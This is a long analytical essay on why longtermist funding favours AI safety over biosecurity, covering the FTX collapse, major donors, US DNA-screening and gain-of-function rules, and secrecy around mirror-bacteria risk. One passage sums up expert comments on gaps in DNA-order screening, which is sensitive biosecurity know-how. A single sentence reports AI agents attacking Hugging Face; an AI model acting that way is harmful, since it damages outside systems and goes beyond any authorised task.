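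Three staff grants supplied 60% of the biosecurity money. Without any staff grants, AI would have received slightly more than biosecurity, and the regranting programme gave AI about 11 times as much. A few people with large budgets therefore put biosecurity ahead of AI, reversing the order that a wider group of longtermists would have chosen. Grant size may explain part of the difference. Two thirds of the regranting programme's grants were under $50,000, which can support one AI researcher for a while but does much less for a project that needs a laboratory or equipment.

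The fund might not have kept favouring biosecurity. Later in 2022 it offered prizes for arguments that would change its view of AI. Its managers evidently thought that their spending should depend heavily on which view of AI was right, and a winning entry could have shifted their grants toward AI or away from it. FTX collapsed before they could act on the results.

### Guarding Against Pandemics

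Bankman-Fried's spending on pandemics went well beyond the fund. Diamond's investigation for *The Washington Post*, *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention*, reported that Bankman-Fried, his brother Gabe and their network had put at least $70 million into preventing the next pandemic since October 2021. That total probably includes some of the Future Fund's grants, so adding the two amounts would double-count them. Even so, the network was spending at more than twice the rate of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme.

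Much of this money went into politics. Gabe Bankman-Fried's lobby group, Guarding Against Pandemics, campaigned for the full $30 billion that Biden had first requested. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* also lists the 2023 health budget and a proposed moratorium on some risky virus research among the bills the group lobbied on. In 2022, Theodore Schleifer of Puck, quoted by Election Law Blog, wrote that the campaign in Congress had "basically failed to date" and that the brothers had moved on to other plans.

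Those plans went badly too. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, reports $12 million in spending on a California ballot measure to fund public health and virus detection. The measure drew too little support, and its backers postponed it until 2024. The brothers spent over $11 million more on Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity expert who lost a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon. Guarding Against Pandemics also spent about $500,000 on a Denver proposal to fund pandemic research with a marijuana tax, according to InfluenceWatch.

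Some people were suspicious of the brothers' motives before FTX failed. Guarding Against Pandemics endorsed candidates in both parties whom it considered champions of preparedness. Sceptics cited in NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* pointed out that several of these candidates also supported the cryptocurrency industry. One was Ritchie Torres, who had organised the congressional letter for the $30 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried had separately given $2 million to a political committee that promoted crypto-friendly candidates.

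Gabe Bankman-Fried stepped down as director of Guarding Against Pandemics in November 2022, when its principal funder lost his fortune. The group had explained in *Guarding Against Pandemics* that its lobbying was well funded, but that its political committee had to raise money from many smaller donors because of legal limits on campaign contributions.

#### Damage by association

*Beware of MIT Math Wizzes Bearing Gifts*, a hostile commentary from the investment research firm Hedgeye, called pandemic preparedness "inextricably linked" to the FTX scandal and predicted that American policy would turn away from preparedness. But it also cited planned Republican investigations into pandemic spending and the departure of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, either of which could have had the same effect without the scandal.

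Congress's behaviour shows little sign of extra damage from the FTX scandal. It cut most of the preparedness money from Biden's bill before anyone had reason to distrust FTX, and it still raised some preparedness budgets a month after the bankruptcy. The original campaign had failed before the scandal, though the scandal may have made a later one harder.

The collapse did undo some other work. In November 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, agreed to return a grant from the Bankman-Fried family for reporting on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, so that the money could go to FTX's customers. Some scientists had disliked the Bankman-Fried brothers' giving for reasons unrelated to fraud. Devex reports that the virologist Angela Rasmussen objected to grants for companies that implied malicious virologists could start a pandemic.

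### Which field lost more

The Future Fund's senior staff resigned as FTX failed. By then it was unclear how much of the $132 million had reached recipients, according to Slashdot's *Will FTX's Collapse Strand Scientists?*, which cites the journal *Science*. Some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

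Biosecurity lost more funding than AI, both in dollars and relative to its size. The Future Fund's $20 million for AI added at most 28% to Open Philanthropy's AI grants, which totaled at least $72 million in 2022. The fund's $30 million for biosecurity and recovery at least matched Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants in a normal year. Including the Bankman-Fried brothers' political spending makes biosecurity's loss larger.

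The gap in 2024 might have been much narrower if the Future Fund had survived. The table adds hypothetical Future Fund grants to Coefficient Giving's actual totals for that year. In the middle row, the fund gives as much in all of 2024 as it did in its first four months. In the last row, it keeps up its early pace all year.

| 2024 funding | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
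| Coefficient Giving alone | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| With the fund's first four months repeated once | $188 million | $60 million | 3.1 |
| With the fund's early pace all year | $228 million | $120 million | 1.9 |

On a logarithmic scale, the collapse would then account for between a third and two thirds of the shift from the equal split of 2019. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that Open Philanthropy would have given biosecurity just as much even if there had been another large donor in the field, and that the fund would have kept its early split while the rest of the movement turned towards AI.

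Open Philanthropy soon added several times as much AI funding as the collapse had removed, but it did not expand biosecurity funding until 2025. That year's increase was slightly larger than the amount the Future Fund had given to biosecurity and recovery in its first four months. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding barely changed, because AI funding also doubled. If the collapse had been the main cause of the gap, the ratio should have fallen.

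The FTX collapse helps explain why biosecurity did not grow in 2023 and 2024, after Bankman-Fried's network had briefly given it so much money. It does little to explain why AI rose, because AI also lost funding in the collapse and grew anyway.

### How much each field depends on Coefficient Giving

The more a field depends on one donor, the more it loses when that donor cuts its grants. If a funder halves its grants, a field that gets 90% of its money from that funder loses 45% of its income, while a field that gets 50% loses 25%. So if AI had more independent donors than biosecurity, a similar cut by Coefficient Giving would harm biosecurity more.

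The best-documented second donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 he used twelve evaluators, who estimated how valuable further money would be to each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The total came to $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

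The fund does not divide its total by cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% ($29.4 million) went to AI and 7% ($2.6 million) to biosecurity. Its author used the websites of 89 recipients to assign each to one or two causes. For organisations that worked on more than one, the author calculated a minimum and a maximum for each cause and took the average. The range for biosecurity was only about $300,000 either side of the estimate.

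The fund's list of grants supports the low figure for biosecurity. The fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. The two grants add up to the minimum in the forum estimate. SecureBio is also the receiving charity for SecureDNA's grant, so nearly all of Tallinn's biosecurity money in that round went through one organisation.

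Comparing the two funders gives a rough measure of concentration.

| 2025 | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the two | 92% | 96% |

The table overstates Coefficient Giving's share of funding in both fields because it leaves out smaller funders such as Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. Still, among longtermist donors, AI is only slightly less dependent on Coefficient Giving than biosecurity is. If Coefficient Giving halved its grants, AI would lose 46% of the funding in the table and biosecurity 48%.

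Before FTX failed, biosecurity depended less than AI did on a single longtermist donor. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied at least 78% of the AI grants that it and the FTX Future Fund made, but only 40% to 50% of the biosecurity grants. Biosecurity had briefly had two large longtermist donors, and the collapse left it with one.

AI has an advantage in absolute terms. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending per worker, Tallinn's grants would support about 90 people in AI and six in biosecurity. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, several AI organisations could keep going while they looked for new donors. AI companies also fund their own safety research. Biosecurity gets less protection from government biodefence money, because little of it covers engineered worst cases.

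Tallinn has tried to make his grantees less dependent on him. About 28% of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money elsewhere. Neither SecureBio nor SecureDNA received one. The fund expected to give another $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to Granted AI, a grant directory.

Tallinn's choices are also evidence that AI's lead reflects more than one donor's preference. Using a separate process with different evaluators, he favoured AI over biosecurity by more than 11 to 1, about twice Coefficient Giving's ratio. The Future Fund's regrantors had also favoured AI. These groups overlap socially and read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. But it suggests that replacing one large funder with several smaller ones would not have restored an equal split.

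### New money from AI companies

The next large donor may be the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its predecessor gave out only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The foundation gained access to far more money after OpenAI restructured in 2025, and in March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, this includes early investments towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", the foundation's term for protecting society from the risks of AI.

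Biosecurity is one of four initial areas in the resilience programme, alongside computer security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation will prioritise defences that work against any pathogen. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the programme.

The foundation had not said how much of this would go to biosecurity. An even split would give each area about $33 million. That would add roughly a fifth to what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity by September 2026, but about 3% to what it expected to commit to AI that year. Equal donations to the two fields would therefore reduce biosecurity's dependence on Coefficient Giving more than AI's.

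Curing diseases has received more so far. The foundation announced $100 million in life science grants in April 2026, beginning with Alzheimer's disease, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Jacob Trefethen, who leads that work, came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants. A new donor that hires from an existing one may be less independent of it than their separate funding suggests.

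AI companies are also supporting biosecurity in kind. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access. Credits are worth less than cash to a field that needs respirators and air filters, though they could help researchers design vaccines or detect new pathogens.

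Employees of AI companies may become another major source of funding. Many hold shares that have risen sharply in value, and they are among the most likely to become the new philanthropists that Coefficient Giving expects. Their preferences are hard to predict. They may favour AI work because they know the field best and trust their own judgement about it, but those who already work on AI safety might prefer to fund work on a different risk.

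### Whether AI wealth biases donors

Several AI safety funders also profit from AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. Such donors have a financial reason to believe that AI will transform the world. They might also favor research that helps companies sell their products safely over campaigns that would slow the companies down.

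The order of events weakens this explanation for AI's lead, because Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. Expecting transformative AI could also have led people both to fund safety work and to buy shares in AI companies. Bankman-Fried is a counterexample, since FTX was a large investor in Anthropic but the Future Fund gave more to biosecurity than to AI.

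Some of the grants also go against the donors' financial interests, so protecting an investment is unlikely to be the motive for them. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI.

These replies help explain how the donors came to favour AI, but they do less to rule out bias now. A person who invested because of a sincere belief may still find that belief harder to give up once a fortune depends on it. The movement's members, few of whom can own comparable stakes, also put AI first, but they probably wanted a smaller gap between AI and biosecurity than the donors created. That difference could reflect the donors' bias or their better information.

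Donors whose wealth comes from AI could also be biased in favour of biosecurity. If better masks and cleaner air make an engineered pandemic less deadly, an AI company can worry less about misuse when it releases a model with advanced biology capabilities. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in biosecurity is equally consistent with this motive and with concern for the public.

The donors' shared source of wealth is a separate risk, whatever their motives. Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and AI company employees can decide on grants independently, but a fall in the value of AI companies would make them all poorer at once. Biosecurity would then lose some of its newest donors because of events in another field, as it did when FTX failed.

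## AI policy and biosecurity policy since 2023

Longtermists may also have turned to AI because governments did. In 2023 American and British officials began to act on the risk of an AI catastrophe, while Congress was taking money back from pandemic programmes. Official interest makes a field look more tractable. If this explains AI's lead, longtermists should have moved people and money into AI in response to the events of 2023. The lead should also have shrunk after January 2025, when President Trump revoked the main American policy on AI and the federal government began to add new rules on biosecurity.

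### The opening in 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, released a one-sentence statement in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Days later, the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for other governments and AI companies.

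The signatories of the May statement said governments should take AI as seriously as pandemics, but Congress was losing interest in pandemics and had already refused to fund the 2021 preparedness plan.

Open Philanthropy had been funding AI policy work for years by then. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, lists 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly to influence AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. Open Philanthropy thought that few others in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI and that their reasons were understandable, one being that the problems "may be intractable until a later time".

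Access to officials was one obstacle, and another was that Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour developers in countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy gave an example of how this uncertainty lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units in expectation. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20, even though benefit is still twice as likely as harm.

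Both outcomes are more likely when officials are ready to act, so a policy opening is most useful to a funder that already knows what to ask for. Open Philanthropy had some candidate proposals by April 2023, when Luke Muehlhauser published "12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy" on its blog.

According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, its grantees contributed to the Bletchley summit, the American executive order and the first international dialogue on AI safety between the United States and China. In the review itself, Open Philanthropy said a "chaotic macro environment" had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. But the expansion was not specific to AI, since its catastrophic risk programmes include biosecurity. The new jobs it advertised in September 2023 were also for the whole catastrophic risks team.

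Karnofsky moved towards policy when he left his role as director of AI strategy to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, according to Open Philanthropy's newsletter. The newsletter also invited proposals for the AI governance and policy team.

Open Philanthropy's incomplete grant data show no matching jump in 2023, and Coefficient Giving's later AI totals appear to leave out most policy work. The policy opening in 2023 could therefore have widened the funding gap only indirectly, perhaps by convincing donors and recruits that AI was a serious subject. It may have had a greater effect on the number of people in the field, nearly half of whom worked on policy and other non-technical subjects by 2025.

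### The biosecurity measure in the AI order

Biden's AI order also changed biosecurity policy. Companies make DNA to order, so a person who cannot obtain a dangerous virus could order pieces of its genome and try to assemble them. To prevent this, suppliers can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. The AI order told federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders.

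The idea of screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids was about 20 years old by 2023. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed with a notice on screening, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The White House again recommended better screening in its 2022 biodefence strategy, according to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. On 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the AI order, HHS published baseline standards for the industry in *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

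The White House science office (OSTP) carried out the order the following April with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which it described as a way to manage "the risks of AI". According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, suppliers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and from October 2026 every stretch of 50. From that date they also had to look for customers who split a dangerous sequence across several orders. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The framework largely referred them to the health department's 2023 guidance for customer checks, record-keeping and data security.

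Biosecurity specialists deserve the credit for the measure's content. The AI order set a deadline and tied the standards to federal research funding, which 14 years of guidance had not done. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on the EA Forum, mentions both sources of the measure. Some members of Congress had also wanted mandatory screening, so it might have come without the AI order, but probably later.

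This is evidence that AI policy was more tractable in 2023, because even a biosecurity measure advanced faster as part of an AI policy. It is weaker evidence for prioritizing AI risk work, because a funder who had spent the previous decade on AI alone would have had no screening standard ready to put in the order.

### American biosecurity rules since 2025

The screening requirement outlasted the order that created it. In May 2025, Trump signed a separate order on the safety of biological research. It gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, add enforcement, and find ways to cover buyers who don't receive federal funding.

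Accounts of what happened in the meantime conflict. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the Trump administration "nixed" Biden's framework. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found that the new order did not explicitly cancel it, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a summary of research rules, treats the existing requirements of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as in force until the replacement takes full effect. The old rules evidently remained, but suppliers had good reason to be unsure how long they would last. ARI, an AI policy group, urged Congress in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to put screening into law to avoid "policy whiplash between administrations".

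#### Dangerous research

The first new policy to result from Trump's biology order was a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could make a biological agent more harmful. The White House approved the ban on 20 July 2026. It replaced a 2024 policy on the same subject, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

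The ban covers any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, officials must decide whether a project seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and whether the result could seriously harm society. Less clear cases can still receive funding after an independent body reviews them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

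In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would fund.

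The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He points out that most of its seven categories of research had appeared in a 2004 report, 22 years before the ban. He adds that purely computational research remains allowed in most cases, and that the White House will set up a group to monitor work that combines AI with biology.

#### DNA orders

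The replacement for the screening framework arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes:

- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will test them with simulated attacks.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
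- Screeners must report suspicious orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, with penalties of up to five years without federal funding.

NIH grantees must buy DNA from approved suppliers by July 2027 and benchtop machines by October 2027.

Under new US rules on synthetic DNA, the government will check whether suppliers really screen. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers this real progress. The checks are a bigger advance than the requirement to use suppliers that screen, which NIH had imposed on its grantees since April 2025. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, therefore overstates the change when it calls the requirement the first of its kind.

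王 also quoted experts who described several ways around the rules. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that suppliers need not screen pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides, so an attacker could order many short pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that people can modify existing DNA instead of synthesising it. Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

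The largest gap in the DNA screening rules is that they exempt private buyers and suppliers that sell only to them. These suppliers have little reason to pay for screening. Foreign suppliers can also ignore the rules if they don't need federally funded American customers. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

Partial coverage is a serious weakness because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a particular order, a randomly chosen supplier would stop it 72% of the time, while an attacker who tried five such suppliers would have about an 81% chance of finding one that filled it. But each attempt would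 risk a report to the FBI. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless.

#### AI's influence on the new rules

Biosecurity's progress after 2025 was partly connected to AI. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, national security experts and executives of DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). ChinaTalk argues that, for officials in Washington, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" until that year's AI incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, made them take AI risks more seriously.

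AI may have made officials hurry, but it did not start the process. Trump's biology order came more than a year before the Hugging Face attack. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support, and biosecurity incidents. DNA companies have a commercial reason to support regulation. Jason Gammack, who runs one, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier can win orders by skipping the screening that its competitors pay for.

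### Comparing the results

By late 2026, the United States had stronger federal rules on biosecurity than on AI. There was more legislation on AI, but it came from New York and the European Union.

| Measure | Legal force | Who it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American policy on dangerous biological research | Condition of federal funding | Federally funded researchers and institutions | Issued July 2026 |
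| American policy on DNA orders | Condition of federal funding | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Issued November 2026, full force in October 2027 |
| White House accord on AI | None | Six companies that signed voluntarily | Signed September 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law | Developers of the most advanced AI models | In force from January 2027 |
| European Union's AI Act | Law | Companies offering AI in the EU | Enforcement powers from 2026, some duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

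The two American biosecurity policies carry penalties, while companies can leave the AI accord without breaking any law. But both policies are executive branch decisions, as Biden's AI order was, and a later president could withdraw them. Congress could make screening permanent and extend it to private buyers. A bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In November, NTI hoped the next Congress would pass a bill combining this one with a House bill.

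The policies also differ in how much of the risk they address. DNA screening makes one route to an engineered pandemic harder but would not help anyone survive a pandemic. 王 reports Gronvall's view that screening is only one tool among many, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness also need more resources. The AI laws have a broader subject but may still do little about the systems longtermists fear most.

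### Did priorities follow tractability?

The AI order ended in January 2025 after less than 15 months, and the new administration preferred voluntary commitments to regulation. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding still barely changed that year, and the 2026 figures show no clear reversal. This suggests that longtermists were not following American policy results, since AI's lead should have shrunk if they were.

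The lack of a reversal has reasonable explanations. Policy groups that formed in 2023 still needed money in 2025, and they could also work in New York and the European Union. A hostile government can make policy work more valuable if that work might prevent a harmful decision. Given these explanations, tractability could still have mattered, but it is hard to tell what evidence would count against that idea.

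Biosecurity's growth fits the policy record a little better, since that growth began in 2025, the year of Trump's biology order. But most of the federal action came in the second half of 2026, and Coefficient Giving did not list better opportunities in Washington among its main reasons for expanding. Much of the biosecurity work that longtermists consider most tractable, such as stockpiling respirators, also does not require new regulation.

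In 2023, AI experts suddenly gained better access to officials, who invited them to summits, asked for their advice and put some of it into an executive order. Such access is worth funding if it leads to lasting rules, and nobody at the time could be sure that the order would be revoked so soon. A funder who judged by results would have been more cautious, because longtermists also had access to officials while campaigning for the 2021 pandemic plan, and Congress still refused to fund it.

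Biosecurity would not have been an obvious winner on results at the time either, because its main successes came three years later, after two decades of work on standards that most politicians had ignored. But DNA screening was a well-developed proposal throughout the period, with support from industry and both parties, so a lack of promising policy work cannot explain why biosecurity funding stayed level until 2025.

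## Mirror bacteria and the cost of secrecy in biosecurity

Biosecurity may also have stayed small because the people who knew most about its worst threats would not describe them in public. Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Many longtermists in biosecurity avoid discussing specific ways to start a global catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy's staff had a reputation for being especially cautious. Newcomers and donors who could not see why the threat was serious had a reason to choose AI instead. Mirror bacteria are a useful test of this idea because a small group discussed the danger privately for years and then published it in detail.

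### From private worry to public warning

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses only one form for its DNA and only one for its proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can yet make, would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

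Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, after another team made the first mirror-image protein. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that nobody examined the danger thoroughly until a funder took an interest.

| Date | Step | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2016 | Open Philanthropy compiles files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone on its biosecurity team suggests mirror life | Staff of one funder |
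| 2019 | Open Philanthropy begins funding research on biosecurity, including mirror life | Kevin Esvelt of MIT |
| February 2022 | Esvelt describes his worries at a restaurant near Washington | David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford |
| 2022 to early 2024 | Relman consults other experts, and a group then tries to disprove the danger | Ecologists, immunologists, microbiologists and chemists |
| Second half of 2024 | Scientists write up the findings and brief governments | 38 authors, and officials in several countries |
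| December 2024 | *Science* publishes the paper, alongside a 299-page technical report | Everyone |

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. One participant, John Glass, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation then awarded a grant of about $4 million. The scientists did not know that Open Philanthropy was looking into the danger. Secrecy delayed the warning to some of the people who most needed it, including Glass, who builds synthetic cells, which could one day provide a route to mirror bacteria. He became concerned only in early 2024, two years after Esvelt had spoken to Relman.

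The private stage was still useful. Relman hoped that the experts he consulted would find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning. James Smith, who helped coordinate the paper, told 80,000 Hours that he was sceptical at first. He changed his mind partly because leading immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists had looked for a flaw and found none. He also worried that readers would dismiss the paper as science fiction, which would have been more likely if a few people had announced the danger before anyone had checked the argument.

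*Technical report on mirror bacteria*, a post on the EA Forum, reproduces the scientists' two main reasons for publishing. First, well-meaning researchers were already working towards mirror bacteria, and nobody could persuade them to stop without explaining why. Second, the technical barriers were still high enough that anyone hoping to succeed within a decade would need many skilled scientists and a large budget. A warning could therefore stop legitimate laboratories from contributing while giving little practical help to someone who wanted to cause harm soon.

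Both reasons depend on facts about mirror bacteria that may not be true of other threats. If a few people could already make a weapon with ordinary equipment, publishing the method would help them immediately, and there might be no well-meaning project to stop. The scientists wrote that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. Their success is therefore weak evidence that biosecurity's norms are too strict in general.

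### What publication changed

The warning quickly affected research. Two of its authors reported in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all efforts to create mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Ornes reports that UNESCO has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells.

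Publication also helped attract donors from outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which had supported the assessment, helped fund a new organisation directed by Smith, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The other initial donors were the Sloan, Packard, and Gordon and Betty Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison. This group is unusually broad for longtermist biosecurity, which gets most of its money from one funder. Their combined contribution is unclear, so it is hard to tell how much new money publication brought in.

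The effect on recruitment was modest at first. In 2025 Smith estimated that about ten people worked full-time on the risks of mirror bacteria, and he thought that in many countries a newcomer could become the national expert on the relevant policy within weeks or months. Before publication, only people who heard about the danger privately could choose to work on it. Smith was one of them. He had been planning to work on AI safety in the longer term, but he heard about mirror bacteria in mid-2024 and left his other work within two weeks.

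Publication also let sceptics reply. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Others have pointed out that some sugar molecules on ordinary pathogens come in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a release being catastrophic was probably more than 10%, but not necessarily more than 80%. Outsiders can now compare these views and ask what evidence would settle the disagreement.

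*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) found that awareness of these risks was still limited outside specialist communities. Publishing information about a danger makes it possible for newcomers to learn about it, but someone still has to bring it to their attention.

### How secrecy can keep a field small

Secrecy makes it hard for newcomers to judge whether a threat is real. In a 2023 EA Forum discussion, an organiser of a local effective altruism group described members who decided that biological risks were probably not existential and moved on to other causes. Some were biologists and engineers who would have suited the field well. The organiser could not answer them because none of them had seen the scenarios that worried specialists.

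The organiser saw three options: ask members to trust the specialists, find a public example that was convincing but safe, or let people keep undervaluing the field. Another participant doubted that a safe example was possible, since a scenario detailed enough to persuade a determined sceptic might not be worth the danger of publishing. About a year and a half later, mirror bacteria turned out to be a convincing and safe example. A commenter on *Technical report on mirror bacteria* thought that even people more worried about other, secret threats could now cite mirror bacteria to explain why they wanted better defences.

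Donors have a similar problem when they compare causes. They need to know roughly how likely a biological catastrophe is and how much a grant would reduce that chance, but the reasoning behind an estimate may be confidential. Cotra took her figure of 1–3% largely from Snyder-Beattie. Relying on him may be sensible for a colleague who can question him privately, but a donor who can't has to accept the estimate on trust or ignore it.

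If specialists keep their lists of problems private, newcomers cannot easily suggest new solutions. One researcher complained in 2023 that junior people concentrated on a few approved ideas and kept asking whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light. Project lists are easier to share, and the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tessa Alexanian and Janvi Ahuja on Synthetic Biology and GCBRs* links to a collection of public ones. But a list of projects doesn't show which threats each project would stop or which threats the list leaves out.

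Secrecy also affects hiring. A junior researcher who works on a sensitive subject may have no publications to show the next employer, who must then rely on recommendations from people already in the field. One participant in the discussion chose to work on germicidal ultraviolet light partly because it was safe to talk about, though they suspected that more sensitive work might do more good. The researcher who started the discussion said that Open Philanthropy controlled access to nearly all efforts to build the movement's biosecurity community, and that its staff had little time for private conversations. Each new recruit who needed a confidential briefing would have taken more of that time.

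Relying on a small circle can make mistakes harder to catch. One expert told Franz and Alexanian that some senior people were overconfident about how a catastrophe would happen, and that others deferred to them too readily. Another complained of groupthink in the movement's biosecurity community. The mirror bacteria group reduced this problem by bringing in scientists from many fields, including some who had wanted to create mirror life.

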